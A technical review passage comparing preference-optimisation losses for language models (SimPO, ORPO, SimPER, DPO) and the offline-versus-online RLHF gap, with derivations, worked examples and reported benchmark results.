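Doubling both perplexities leaves SimPO's loss unchanged, so a model can reduce this loss while making both responses less likely. ORPO's first term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, directly opposes this. In SimPER, the gradient on each response's average log-likelihood has a weight of 1/P, where P is the response's perplexity. A rejected response therefore has a weight of 0.5 at a perplexity of 2 but only 0.05 at a perplexity of 20, so training does little to lower its likelihood further once it is unlikely.

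According to *SimPER*, this fading weight is why the likelihood of chosen responses falls less than it does under SimPO. The paper also argues that under DPO and SimPO the gradient on the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, because the formula divides by that probability. This overstates the problem, since the gradient of a probability shrinks in proportion to the probability and the two effects cancel. A drawback of the fading weight is that good responses with a low probability get only a weak push upwards, although the model may learn the most from them.

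### Reported results

The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had only supervised training before the preference stage, and "Instruct" models are the versions that Mistral and Meta released for chat.

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
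| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |

The SimPER row comes from *SimPER* and the other rows come from Meng and colleagues. The comparison in *SimPER* repeats their figures for DPO and SimPO exactly, so it is not a second test of SimPO. The models and the judge date from 2024 or earlier, and the table is now mainly of historical interest.

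Meng and colleagues tested ORPO independently, and it scored below DPO in all four settings. To make the comparison fair, they started ORPO from the same supervised model as the other methods, which they report helped it. Hong and colleagues had earlier reported that ORPO did better than DPO. In their experiments, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 6.35% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.78% with DPO. Their DPO baseline was weak, though, and with Llama 2 it produced output that they could not evaluate. On smaller models, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 42% to 71% of comparisons, with the higher figures for the largest model.

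The ranking of the methods changes on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Mistral-7B Base scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO, 22.2% after SimPO and 42.2% after ORPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term protects mathematical ability, but Mistral-7B Instruct fell from 40.5% to 36.9% with ORPO. For Llama-3-8B Base, *SimPER* reports 51.0% with SimPER and 31.5% with SimPO.

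None of the three losses contains a reward model, but reward models affected some of the results. For the Instruct settings, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. For their best-known result, which raised Gemma-2-9B from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, they ranked the samples with a stronger reward model. SimPO also saved a modest amount of computation, taking about 20% less time and using about 10% less memory than an ordinary implementation of DPO. Meng and colleagues note that a DPO implementation that computed the reference log-likelihoods separately could match SimPO's memory use.

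### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

SimPO began as an empirical recipe without a derivation like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random. For one prompt, the objective is

maximise over π: E_π[ r(x,y) ] + α · H(π),

where H(π) = −E_π[ log π(y|x) ] is the entropy and α > 0 sets its weight. With N possible responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log N − H(π). The objective is therefore the RLHF objective with a uniform reference policy and β = α, apart from a constant. Its optimum is

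π(y|x) = exp( r(x,y)/α ) / Z(x).

Substituting this optimum into the Bradley–Terry model, as in DPO's derivation, leaves

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x) ).

Minimising the negative logarithm of this is the same as SimPO with γ = 0 and no division by length. At α = 1, it is also the direct method in Swamy and colleagues' reference-free theorem and has the same optimum in the running example (0.09, 0.24 and 0.67), so the link to SimPO is the new part. Çağatan and Akgün also show that DPO's uniqueness result carries over to rewards of the form α log π.

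They state that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from this derivation. They describe both as practical additions that improve stability and preserve the connection to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. But the additions change the optimum, and the formal guarantees cover only the loss without them.

### What length normalisation changes

Suppose γ = 0 and there is unlimited data on every pair. SimPO's optimum then satisfies

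(α/|y|) · log π(y|x) = r(x,y) + c(x),

where the constant c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The left-hand side is −α times the logarithm of the perplexity. At the optimum, a better response therefore has a lower perplexity, and equally good responses have the same perplexity.

Responses with equal perplexity have different probabilities if their lengths differ. If the only two possible responses are equally good, and so have equal perplexity, but one is twice as long as the other, then the shorter has some probability q and the longer has q². Solving q + q² = 1 gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Without length normalisation they would be 0.5 each. This result depends on the ratio of the lengths, but not on the lengths themselves or on α. The imbalance grows with more alternatives. If there are ten short responses and one that is twice as long, all equally good, each short one has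 a probability of 0.099 and the long one 0.0098.

This bias is useful when there is no reference policy. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words and every text of one, two or three words is an equally good response. Of the 1,110 such texts, 1,000 have three words. The unnormalised optimum gives every text the same probability, so it produces a three-word text 90% of the time. With length normalisation, the shares of one-, two- and three-word texts are 54%, 30% and 16%. For real vocabularies and realistic lengths, an optimum that gives all equally good texts the same probability would almost always produce texts of the maximum length. A KL penalty avoids this because π_ref already assigns sensible probabilities to different lengths.

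Experiments by Meng and colleagues support this. When they removed the length normalisation, Mistral-7B wrote long, repetitive text, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in the Base setting and from 32.1% to 19.1% in the Instruct setting, below DPO in both. They attribute this to training pairs in which the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. The chosen response's total log-likelihood then starts much lower, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to reverse the order. Of the versions they tested, the one without length normalisation is also the closest to the loss that maximum-entropy theory and SimPO have in common, though it kept the margin. The theory therefore does little to explain why SimPO scores well.

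Length normalisation also lowers the effective temperature, even when all responses are equally long. For responses of n tokens, the optimum is proportional to exp(n·r/α), so the effective temperature is α/n. In the running example at α = 1, four-token responses would have probabilities of 0.00, 0.02 and 0.98 instead of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. This explains why SimPO's usual β looks so large next to DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. For a response of 200 tokens, β = 2 multiplies the log-likelihood by 0.01, which is the lower end of the range they searched for DPO's β.

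At that setting, if 70% of people prefer one 200-token response to another, the optimum makes the first more than 10³⁶ times as likely as the second. Trained models are probably nowhere near this ratio. Meng and colleagues train for a single pass through the data, with learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶. Although SimPO's loss has no reference policy, they find a fairly small KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from.

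### What the margin changes

With a margin γ, SimPO's loss no longer corresponds to a model of how people choose. If two responses have equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each a probability of 0.27 of beating the other, and these add up to 0.54 instead of 1. Meng and colleagues justify the margin by analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better when training forces the classes further apart.

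To find the effect on the optimum, suppose a share s of annotators prefers the first of two responses, and let Δ be its lead in implicit reward. The expected loss is

−s · log σ(Δ − γ) − (1 − s) · log σ(−Δ − γ),

and it is lowest where

s · σ(γ − Δ) = (1 − s) · σ(γ + Δ).

For γ = 0, the solution is Δ = log( s/(1 − s) ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The table compares it with the solution for γ = 1.

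| Share preferring the first response | Fitted gap, γ = 0 | Fitted gap, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 |

The margin nearly doubles small gaps and adds almost 1 to large ones. Because it does not stretch all gaps by the same factor, the gaps are no longer additive. In the running example, the target gap is 1.65 between A and B and between B and C, but 2.88 rather than 3.30 between A and C. No set of rewards has all three gaps, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs. With one-token responses, β = 1 and equally common pairs, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.04, 0.17 and 0.79. If annotators see pairs sampled from π_ref, they are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.78. In DPO with an unrestricted model class, the optimum depends on people's preferences and not on which pairs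 the developers labelled most. SimPO with a margin lacks this property, although the effect is small in this example.

Setting the margin γ to 0 lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% in the Base setting, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% in the Instruct setting. Meng and colleagues also found that as the margin grew, the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving while the win rate rose and then fell, so ranking labelled pairs correctly is evidently not enough to make a model write well.

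### Where the other two losses lead

ORPO's two terms have nearly the same optimum in the running example, where responses are one token long and all pairs are equally common. The optimum of the supervised term alone is the distribution of chosen responses, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.54. The optimum of the odds-ratio term alone is the distribution whose log-odds differ by the reward gaps, 0.14, 0.31 and 0.55. The choice of λ therefore makes almost no difference to the population optimum here, and ORPO nearly imitates the chosen responses.

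SimPER behaves very differently. Let a(y) be how often a response is chosen minus how often it is rejected. If all responses have n tokens, minimising the loss means maximising

Σ_y a(y) · π(y|x)^(1/n).

A response with a negative a should have zero probability. Among the others, at the optimum, an extra bit of probability must be worth the same everywhere, so a · π^(1/n − 1) has the same value for each. This gives

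π(y|x) proportional to max(a(y), 0)^(n/(n − 1)).

The formula does not apply when n = 1, because the objective is then the expected value of a. Maximising it is reward maximisation with a as the reward and no regulariser, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest a. For long responses, the exponent is close to 1 and the optimum is nearly proportional to the positive part of a.

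| How pairs are drawn | a(A) | a(B) | a(C) | Optimum, n = 1 | Optimum, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally common | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | C always | C always |
| Both responses sampled from π_ref | −0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 | B always | 0, 0.54 and 0.46 |

When annotators see all pairs equally often, a model trained with SimPER always answers C, regardless of response length. When the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, B does better than C even though people prefer C to B, because C rarely appears and so wins few comparisons. The loss has no hyperparameters, but the mix of pairs in the data has some of the effects that hyperparameters would otherwise have.

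SimPER also favours short responses. If a two-token and a four-token response are chosen equally often and never rejected, their probabilities at the optimum are 0.69 and 0.31.

*SimPER* describes the target differently, stating in its main theorem that minimising the loss approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy and π_chosen, the distribution of chosen responses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it is zero only when the policy equals π_chosen. In the running example, the policy would then have probabilities of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.54 rather than always producing C.

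The proof simplifies the loss before it reaches this conclusion. It removes the division by length and drops the term for rejected responses. It also omits a constant of 1, without which its final inequality would place a distance below a negative number. With the constant restored, what remains is an upper bound:

TV(π_chosen, π) ≤ 1 − E[ π(y_w|x) ], averaged over chosen responses.

Lowering an upper bound on the distance from π_chosen does not necessarily lower the distance itself. A policy equal to π_chosen has a distance of 0 and a bound of 0.58, while a policy that always answers C has a distance and a bound of 0.46. Minimising the bound therefore selects the policy that always answers C, which is almost as far from π_chosen as the untrained reference policy (0.47). The RLHF optimum at β = 1 is at a distance of 0.19, although the RLHF objective is not designed to match π_chosen.

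The claim is exact if annotators only choose one response for each prompt. Then π_chosen puts all its probability on that response, and the bound equals the distance. Many datasets contain a single pair per prompt, but a network generalises across similar prompts whose chosen responses differ, so this case is less common than it seems. The paper's related claim, that SimPER and supervised training would reach identical policies with full coverage and unlimited computation, fails for the same reason. The paper is right to describe SimPER as mode-seeking, and the algebra supports a stronger statement: given enough data, minimising the loss gives no probability to any response that is rejected more often than it is chosen.

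### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

If SimPO is the offline form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the online form might also work. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A learned reward model scored the policy's own samples, and GPT-4o-mini judged the final summaries against human-written ones. The baseline used the usual KL penalty. The alternative replaced it with an entropy bonus, so the policy received

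r(x,y) − (β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

which equals the reward plus β times the logarithm of the response's perplexity. They divided by length because the policy could otherwise have increased the bonus simply by writing more. The bonus therefore pays a policy for producing text that the policy itself finds surprising.

The main risk in such training is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the text gets worse. With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The entropy bonus was tested with six coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5.

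| Parameters | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at every coefficient |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, and better than the starting model |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimised, and no better than the starting model |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised |
| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

Even the stable runs give little evidence that the bonus helps. For the smallest model, setting its coefficient to zero worked about as well, so the low learning rate seems to have kept training stable. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during unstable ones.

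Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond when a policy drifts from π_ref. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable, so it can reward the drift. To test whether large updates caused the problem, they limited each update to the 2.8-billion-parameter model very tightly, but it still drifted and eventually overoptimised. They also reversed the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded low perplexity. This stabilised the smallest model at the higher learning rate, and with a coefficient of 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. No coefficient they tried worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

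The formula for the optimum suggests a further reason. We can add a fourth response, D, to the running example. It is a string of nonsense with a reference probability of one in a million, but a faulty reward model gives it a reward of 5. At α = 1, the maximum-entropy optimum produces D 93% of the time, while the RLHF optimum at β = 1 produces it less than once in 10,000 responses. Without a reference policy, only the reward model separates sensible text from nonsense, and a learned reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Xiao, Li and colleagues' experiment with a plain entropy term fits this account, since it ended in unreadable text.

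The evidence is limited to short summaries by fairly small models from a single family. Çağatan and Akgün tried to include a dialogue dataset but could not reproduce DPO's published results on it. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for that model's failure at every coefficient. They describe the link between entropy and overoptimisation as correlational.

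### Why SimPO still works offline

The offline loss uses only responses that are already in the dataset. The policy's own samples are never scored during training, so it has no chance to discover a nonsense string like D. Çağatan and Akgün consider this only part of the explanation, because DPO also trains on a fixed dataset and can overoptimise within a single pass through it.

They add that the margin may replace the reference policy. DPO's loss subtracts the reference log-likelihood gap, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x), from the policy's gap, whereas SimPO subtracts the constant margin γ. During DPO training of the 1-billion-parameter model, the batch averages of the reference gap stayed within a narrow range, which suggests to them that a constant could have much the same effect.

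Averaging the reference gap hides its sign, though, and the sign affects the optimum. In the running example, the gap is −1.79 when an annotator chooses C over A, and +1.79 when another chooses A over C. These opposite signs make the DPO optimum favour A more than the rewards alone would. The margin has the same sign in both cases, so it cannot indicate which response the reference policy favours. Meng and colleagues' ablation also counts against the margin as the main explanation, because SimPO without it still scored higher than DPO in both Mistral settings (16.8% against 15.1%, and 30.9% against 26.8%).

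A low learning rate is a better-supported explanation. Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion-parameter model offline with SimPO on the same summarisation task. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, it performed well. But this cannot be the whole explanation either, since Meng and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B Instruct and got their best result in the four main settings. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a stronger model and a harder, more varied dataset leave less room for overoptimisation. If so, developers can omit the reference policy from the loss when something else keeps the trained model near its starting point, but must find the right learning rate for each model by trial.

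## The case for an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning

DPO, SimPO, ORPO and SimPER learn only from labelled pairs. Defenders of RLHF's two-stage method argue that the methods are not interchangeable just because they share an optimum in theory. Swamy and colleagues ask why a separate reward model and fresh samples should help at all, since neither adds human information. They prove that neither makes a difference under certain assumptions, so any practical advantage must arise because some of those assumptions do not hold.

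### Offline and online training on the same labels

Offline training uses a fixed set of labelled responses, while online training uses responses the policy produces. To compare them, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

1. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries.
2. For the offline method, they trained this supervised model with DPO on about 93,000 preference pairs.
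3. For the online method, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same supervised model.
4. They then sampled 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data, ranked them with the reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst of the 25.

Both methods used the same loss, optimiser and settings, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates Swamy and colleagues report across three training seeds.

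| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO on samples from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO on samples from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both start from the supervised model and use the same number of updates, online training beats offline training by about 6 percentage points at both model sizes. More offline training does not make up the difference. A second pass through the labelled pairs adds 2.5 points to the smaller model's win rate, while a round of online training adds 9.6. The evaluation used 600 prompts, so a single run's win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A 6-point gap at two model sizes is unlikely to be noise, but the 1.4-point difference between the larger model's two online results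 may be.

To check whether online training merely exploited GPT-4o's preferences, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on a measure that combines fit to the human labels with KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online training improved the offline policy on this measure too.

Swamy and colleagues sampled all the responses in one batch before training, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes, so their experiment tests only part of what "reinforcement learning" usually means. This difference may not matter much. *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of research summaries from the DAIR.AI academy, describes a study in which DPO and GRPO performed about equally when both trained online, and in which updating the sampling policy less often was a reasonable compromise. This is weak evidence because the account is second-hand.

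### Testing the explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these samples come from a reward model fitted to the old data. Given that reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without drawing any samples. The samples are therefore not strictly necessary, though they may still help a real optimiser.

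Others suggest that offline methods do worse at keeping the policy close to π_ref because they control it only through the responses in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO failed to close it. They also note that SimPO performs well without a reference policy.

Redundant samples might also make the optimisation easier, just as filling in more cells of a sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues generated more pairs from the prompts in the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the size of the online training set. The win rate barely changed.

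Online training on top of offline DPO raised the win rate even when the preference data was less varied, which suggests that the gain does not depend on reward models making better use of varied data. The pairs in TL;DR come from many different policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset built from the supervised model's samples alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners.

The same test also gives some support to the view that the source of the samples matters. On the narrower dataset, online DPO on the supervised model's samples only matched offline DPO. The 6-point advantage in the main experiment disappeared once the offline pairs also came from the policy being trained. But the labels also changed, from human to GPT-4o, so the test can't separate the two causes.

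The last explanation is that explicit reward models judge unfamiliar responses better. Swamy and colleagues started from the same network and used the same labels to train three kinds of reward: an explicit reward model, the policy's log-likelihood, and DPO's log-likelihood ratio. On held-out pairs, the explicit model did best and DPO's ratio did worst. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of a large number of new samples. Because all three shared a starting network and labels, the experiment doesn't explain why the explicit model did better on this task.

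### The generation–verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the difference between checking an answer and producing one. Their example is a maze, in which a reward model can learn what a good route is just from examples where routes that reach the goal beat everything else, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

If the true reward is simple, a network may learn it from fewer labels than it would need to learn the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy using computation but no further human judgements. The two-stage method therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

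A simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy. In a small example, every response starts with either "First" or "Maybe", and people care only about whether the answer that follows is right, so a right answer has a reward of 2 and a wrong one has 0, with β = 1. The reference policy uses each opening half the time and answers correctly 90% of the time after "First" and 10% of the time after "Maybe".

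| | Reference policy | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting with "First" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a right answer after "First" | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a right answer after "Maybe" | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The reward doesn't depend on the opening, but the optimal policy strongly favours "First" because a right answer is more likely to follow it. Learning the reward requires finding only one number, the value of being right, while learning the policy directly requires finding all three probabilities in the right-hand column.

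DPO's implicit reward has to represent the same complications. When the answer is right, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole response is 0.566 after either opening. With "First", the opening contributes 0.476 and the answer 0.090; with "Maybe", they contribute −0.940 and 1.506. Each token's log-likelihood ratio thus depends on what is likely to come next. Swamy and colleagues make the same point more generally when they say that the policy's token scores correspond to a Q-function, which measures the value of a choice including everything that may follow it.

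The equivalence theorems can be correct even if rewards and policies are not equally easy to learn. Computing the optimal policy for a reward is hard, while computing a policy's implicit reward only requires taking logarithms.

In a related result, Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would find the same policy as RLHF if it could consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the fitted reward, and that the simple reward class contains the implicit reward of the offline solution. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than fitting a reward model first.

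The explanation also assumes that training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data. Without this tendency, a large reward model would have no advantage, because it could represent complicated rewards too. Swamy and colleagues cite several theories of why this happens, without committing to one. As evidence that summaries are easy to judge, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N samples almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better.

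### Removing the gap on purpose

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when the reward is as hard to learn as the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

They first made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries, which leave the policy few tokens to choose. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, labelled them and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. A round of online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

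They then used a reward that is harder to predict, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model can predict this score exactly only if it has memorised the human-written summary for each post, and a policy that had memorised those summaries could copy them out. When they used ROUGE-L for both the labels and the final evaluation, online training brought no improvement. An extra pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

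Both results match the prediction, but other explanations can account for them. A two-word summary leaves less room for any method to improve it. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the human-written summary of a new post, so it may rank new samples poorly. Any explanation that attributes the benefit of online training to accurate rewards would then predict the same failure.

A third test is less favourable. With unlimited data, the offline method should learn the policy fully, and the gap should vanish. But when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They argue that even the full dataset may be far too small to determine the best policy, and that larger datasets may let the reward model learn more complicated rewards. This is possible, but it means the experiment could hardly have counted against their explanation.

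### When a model class is too small

The methods can also differ for reasons other than learning speed. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the case where data is unlimited but a function class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the function being sought. They measure each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

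| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No, and the classes match | Both methods give the same policy |
| No | No, and one class is larger | Either method can win |

In one of their constructions, a prompt has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad response with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, and β = 0.1. A restricted policy class requires the bad response's log-likelihood ratio to be the average of the good responses' ratios. This might happen if the bad response is a muddled mixture of the two good ones and the network represents it as halfway between them.

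Under this restriction, raising one good response above the bad one pushes the other good response below it by the same amount. People prefer each good response to the bad one 73.1% of the time, so the two preferences cancel out in DPO's loss. The loss is lowest when all three responses have equal probability, whatever the size of the reward or β.

RLHF with the true reward does better. It doesn't have to match the preference rate for every pair, so it can put nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses. If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the best restricted reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while an unrestricted DPO policy reaches the optimum. The table gives the value of the RLHF objective in each case.

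| Where the restriction applies | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policies only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Rewards only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The advantage of RLHF also depends on β. At β = 1, the KL penalty is large enough that RLHF keeps the uniform policy too, so the restriction on policies no longer makes the methods differ.

Shi and colleagues also study an online version of DPO. In their example, the restriction applies to both classes, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β = 1, and there is a cap on how far the policy can move. RLHF and offline DPO both reach a value of 15.6. Online DPO reaches 20.3, because it trains mostly on the responses that the policy now produces and no longer compromises to fit the others. But online DPO's labels reflect people's true preferences between the new samples, so it receives new human information. In Swamy and colleagues'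 experiment, the reward model labels the new samples, so one result can't explain the other.

Fresh labels do not always help. Shi and colleagues give an example in which only the policy class is too small and online DPO reaches the same inferior policy as offline DPO.

These results show that either method can outperform the other, but not how often or by how much. In the example where a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, the values differ by only about 0.000005. In another example, RLHF does better because its only available reward function wrongly rates one good response above the other, which happens to move probability away from the bad one.

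Shi and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on a dataset about harmful content. They weakened a policy by freezing half of its layers, and a reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better with a weak policy and DPO did better with a weak reward model. When both were weak, the methods still differed, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model.

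### Learning a simple reward from few labels

Shi and colleagues also prove that the two methods differ even when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. In their example, which resembles the one with "First" and "Maybe", a response has two tokens, d features describe each token, and the reward for the first token depends on only a small number k of them. The optimal policy's probability for the first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, which can involve all d features.

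The comparison takes the part concerning the second token as known for both methods. With n labelled pairs, a reward learner that favours solutions with few features has an error of at most order √(k · log d / n). The policy's worst-case error is at least of order d/n. The table shows these expressions for d = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constants.

| Labelled pairs | Reward: at most | Policy: at least |
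|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The comparison favours the reward model when data are scarce. The two bounds cross at about 29,000 pairs, and above that this theorem no longer separates the methods. The reward learner may still be more accurate than DPO there, because its actual error may be well below its upper bound. Shi and colleagues also prove a tighter bound of order k · log d / n, which stays below d/n at every sample size, but it applies to a learner that is harder to compute because it must find the best set of k features.

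Both reward learners are designed to find rewards that use few features. Developers do not usually train reward models this way, so the theorem supports Swamy and colleagues' explanation only if ordinary training also favors simple rewards. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and found that the explicit reward models' performance declined less as the data became scarcer.

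### Implicit rewards as judges of new responses

An implicit reward can fit the training labels and still misjudge responses unlike those in the data. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which reported that DPO's implicit reward did worse than an ordinary reward model on such responses. DPO's reward differs from an ordinary one in two ways, since it is a sum over tokens and includes the reference policy. When Swamy and colleagues tested three kinds of reward, each of these differences lowered accuracy.

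*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models that have the same data, loss and language model and differ only in how they compute the reward. Its theory and experiments indicate that implicit reward models perform worse because they rely more on superficial cues from individual tokens.

For example, in a simplified case, a prompt has the responses "Yes", "Sure" and "No", "Yes" is labeled as preferred to "No", and training changes only the network's last layer. DPO's update raises the score of the token "Yes" and lowers the score of "No". If "Yes" and "No" started out equally likely, the implicit reward of "Sure" does not change at first, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes".

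An explicit reward model instead scores the network's internal representation of the response. Suppose the representations are (1, 0) for "Yes", (0.9, 0.1) for "Sure" and (0, 1) for "No". The update changes the reward weights in the direction (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The rewards for the three responses therefore change in the proportions 1, 0.8 and −1, so "Sure" gets most of the increase that "Yes" gets. In full training, the internal representations also change, so an implicit reward can learn that the words are similar too, but less directly.

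Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that implicit rewards do badly because generation is harder than verification. They instead point to reliance on token cues, which could give explicit rewards an advantage even for very short responses. This conflicts with the explanation that Swamy and colleagues prefer. Online training gained almost nothing on the two-word summaries, which is some evidence for Swamy and colleagues, but that test measured the quality of trained policies, not how well each reward judged unfamiliar text. Both causes could also contribute.

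Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied how much of the online advantage comes from the reward model itself. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of conversations. A larger reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, served as the true reward, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, which repeated the cycle of sampling, ranking and training three times.

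Iterative DPO won at both sizes. The explicit preference model's probabilities were closer to the correct ones, and it also picked the better of two newly generated responses more often than the implicit model did. The accuracy result is more reliable than the probability result, because Zhang and colleagues omit β from the formula they print for the implicit model. If they also omitted it from their evaluation, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would appear far too confident, since a correct probability of 0.731 would become 0.99995. Accuracy would not change, because it depends only on which response has the higher reward.

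Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the benefit of the explicit model without sampling. Their method, DP3O, fits an explicit preference model and uses its predicted probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs, so a chosen response might be labelled 0.7 instead of the ordinary 1. Training mixes soft and ordinary labels. They report that DP3O outperformed other offline methods and came close to iterative DPO in about 42% less training time. If so, much of the online advantage comes from the explicit model and does not require fresh samples.

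This also helps to resolve the puzzle about information. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73.1% of the time. A single label, recorded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.197 around that rate. If a reward model predicts a rate of 0.8, its squared error is only 0.005. The model has no information beyond the labels, but it combines many of them to estimate the rate for this pair. This advantage depends on the reward model being accurate, as Zhang and colleagues' theory also requires, because its systematic errors do not average out over a large dataset as random label errors do.

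### Small models and over-optimised rewards

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, trained on summaries, conversations or short safety prompts. Larger policies may learn to generate good responses more easily, or the gap may widen on harder tasks. Swamy and colleagues predict that it will widen for multi-turn conversations and agents, where planning matters more, but their experiments do not include such tasks. The judges are also mostly other models, including GPT-4o and synthetic rewards that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

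A policy trained with an explicit reward model moves towards responses that score well, including those whose scores are too high. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as over-optimisation, which Çağatan and Akgün also observed. They conclude that neither policies nor reward models generalise very well to unfamiliar text.

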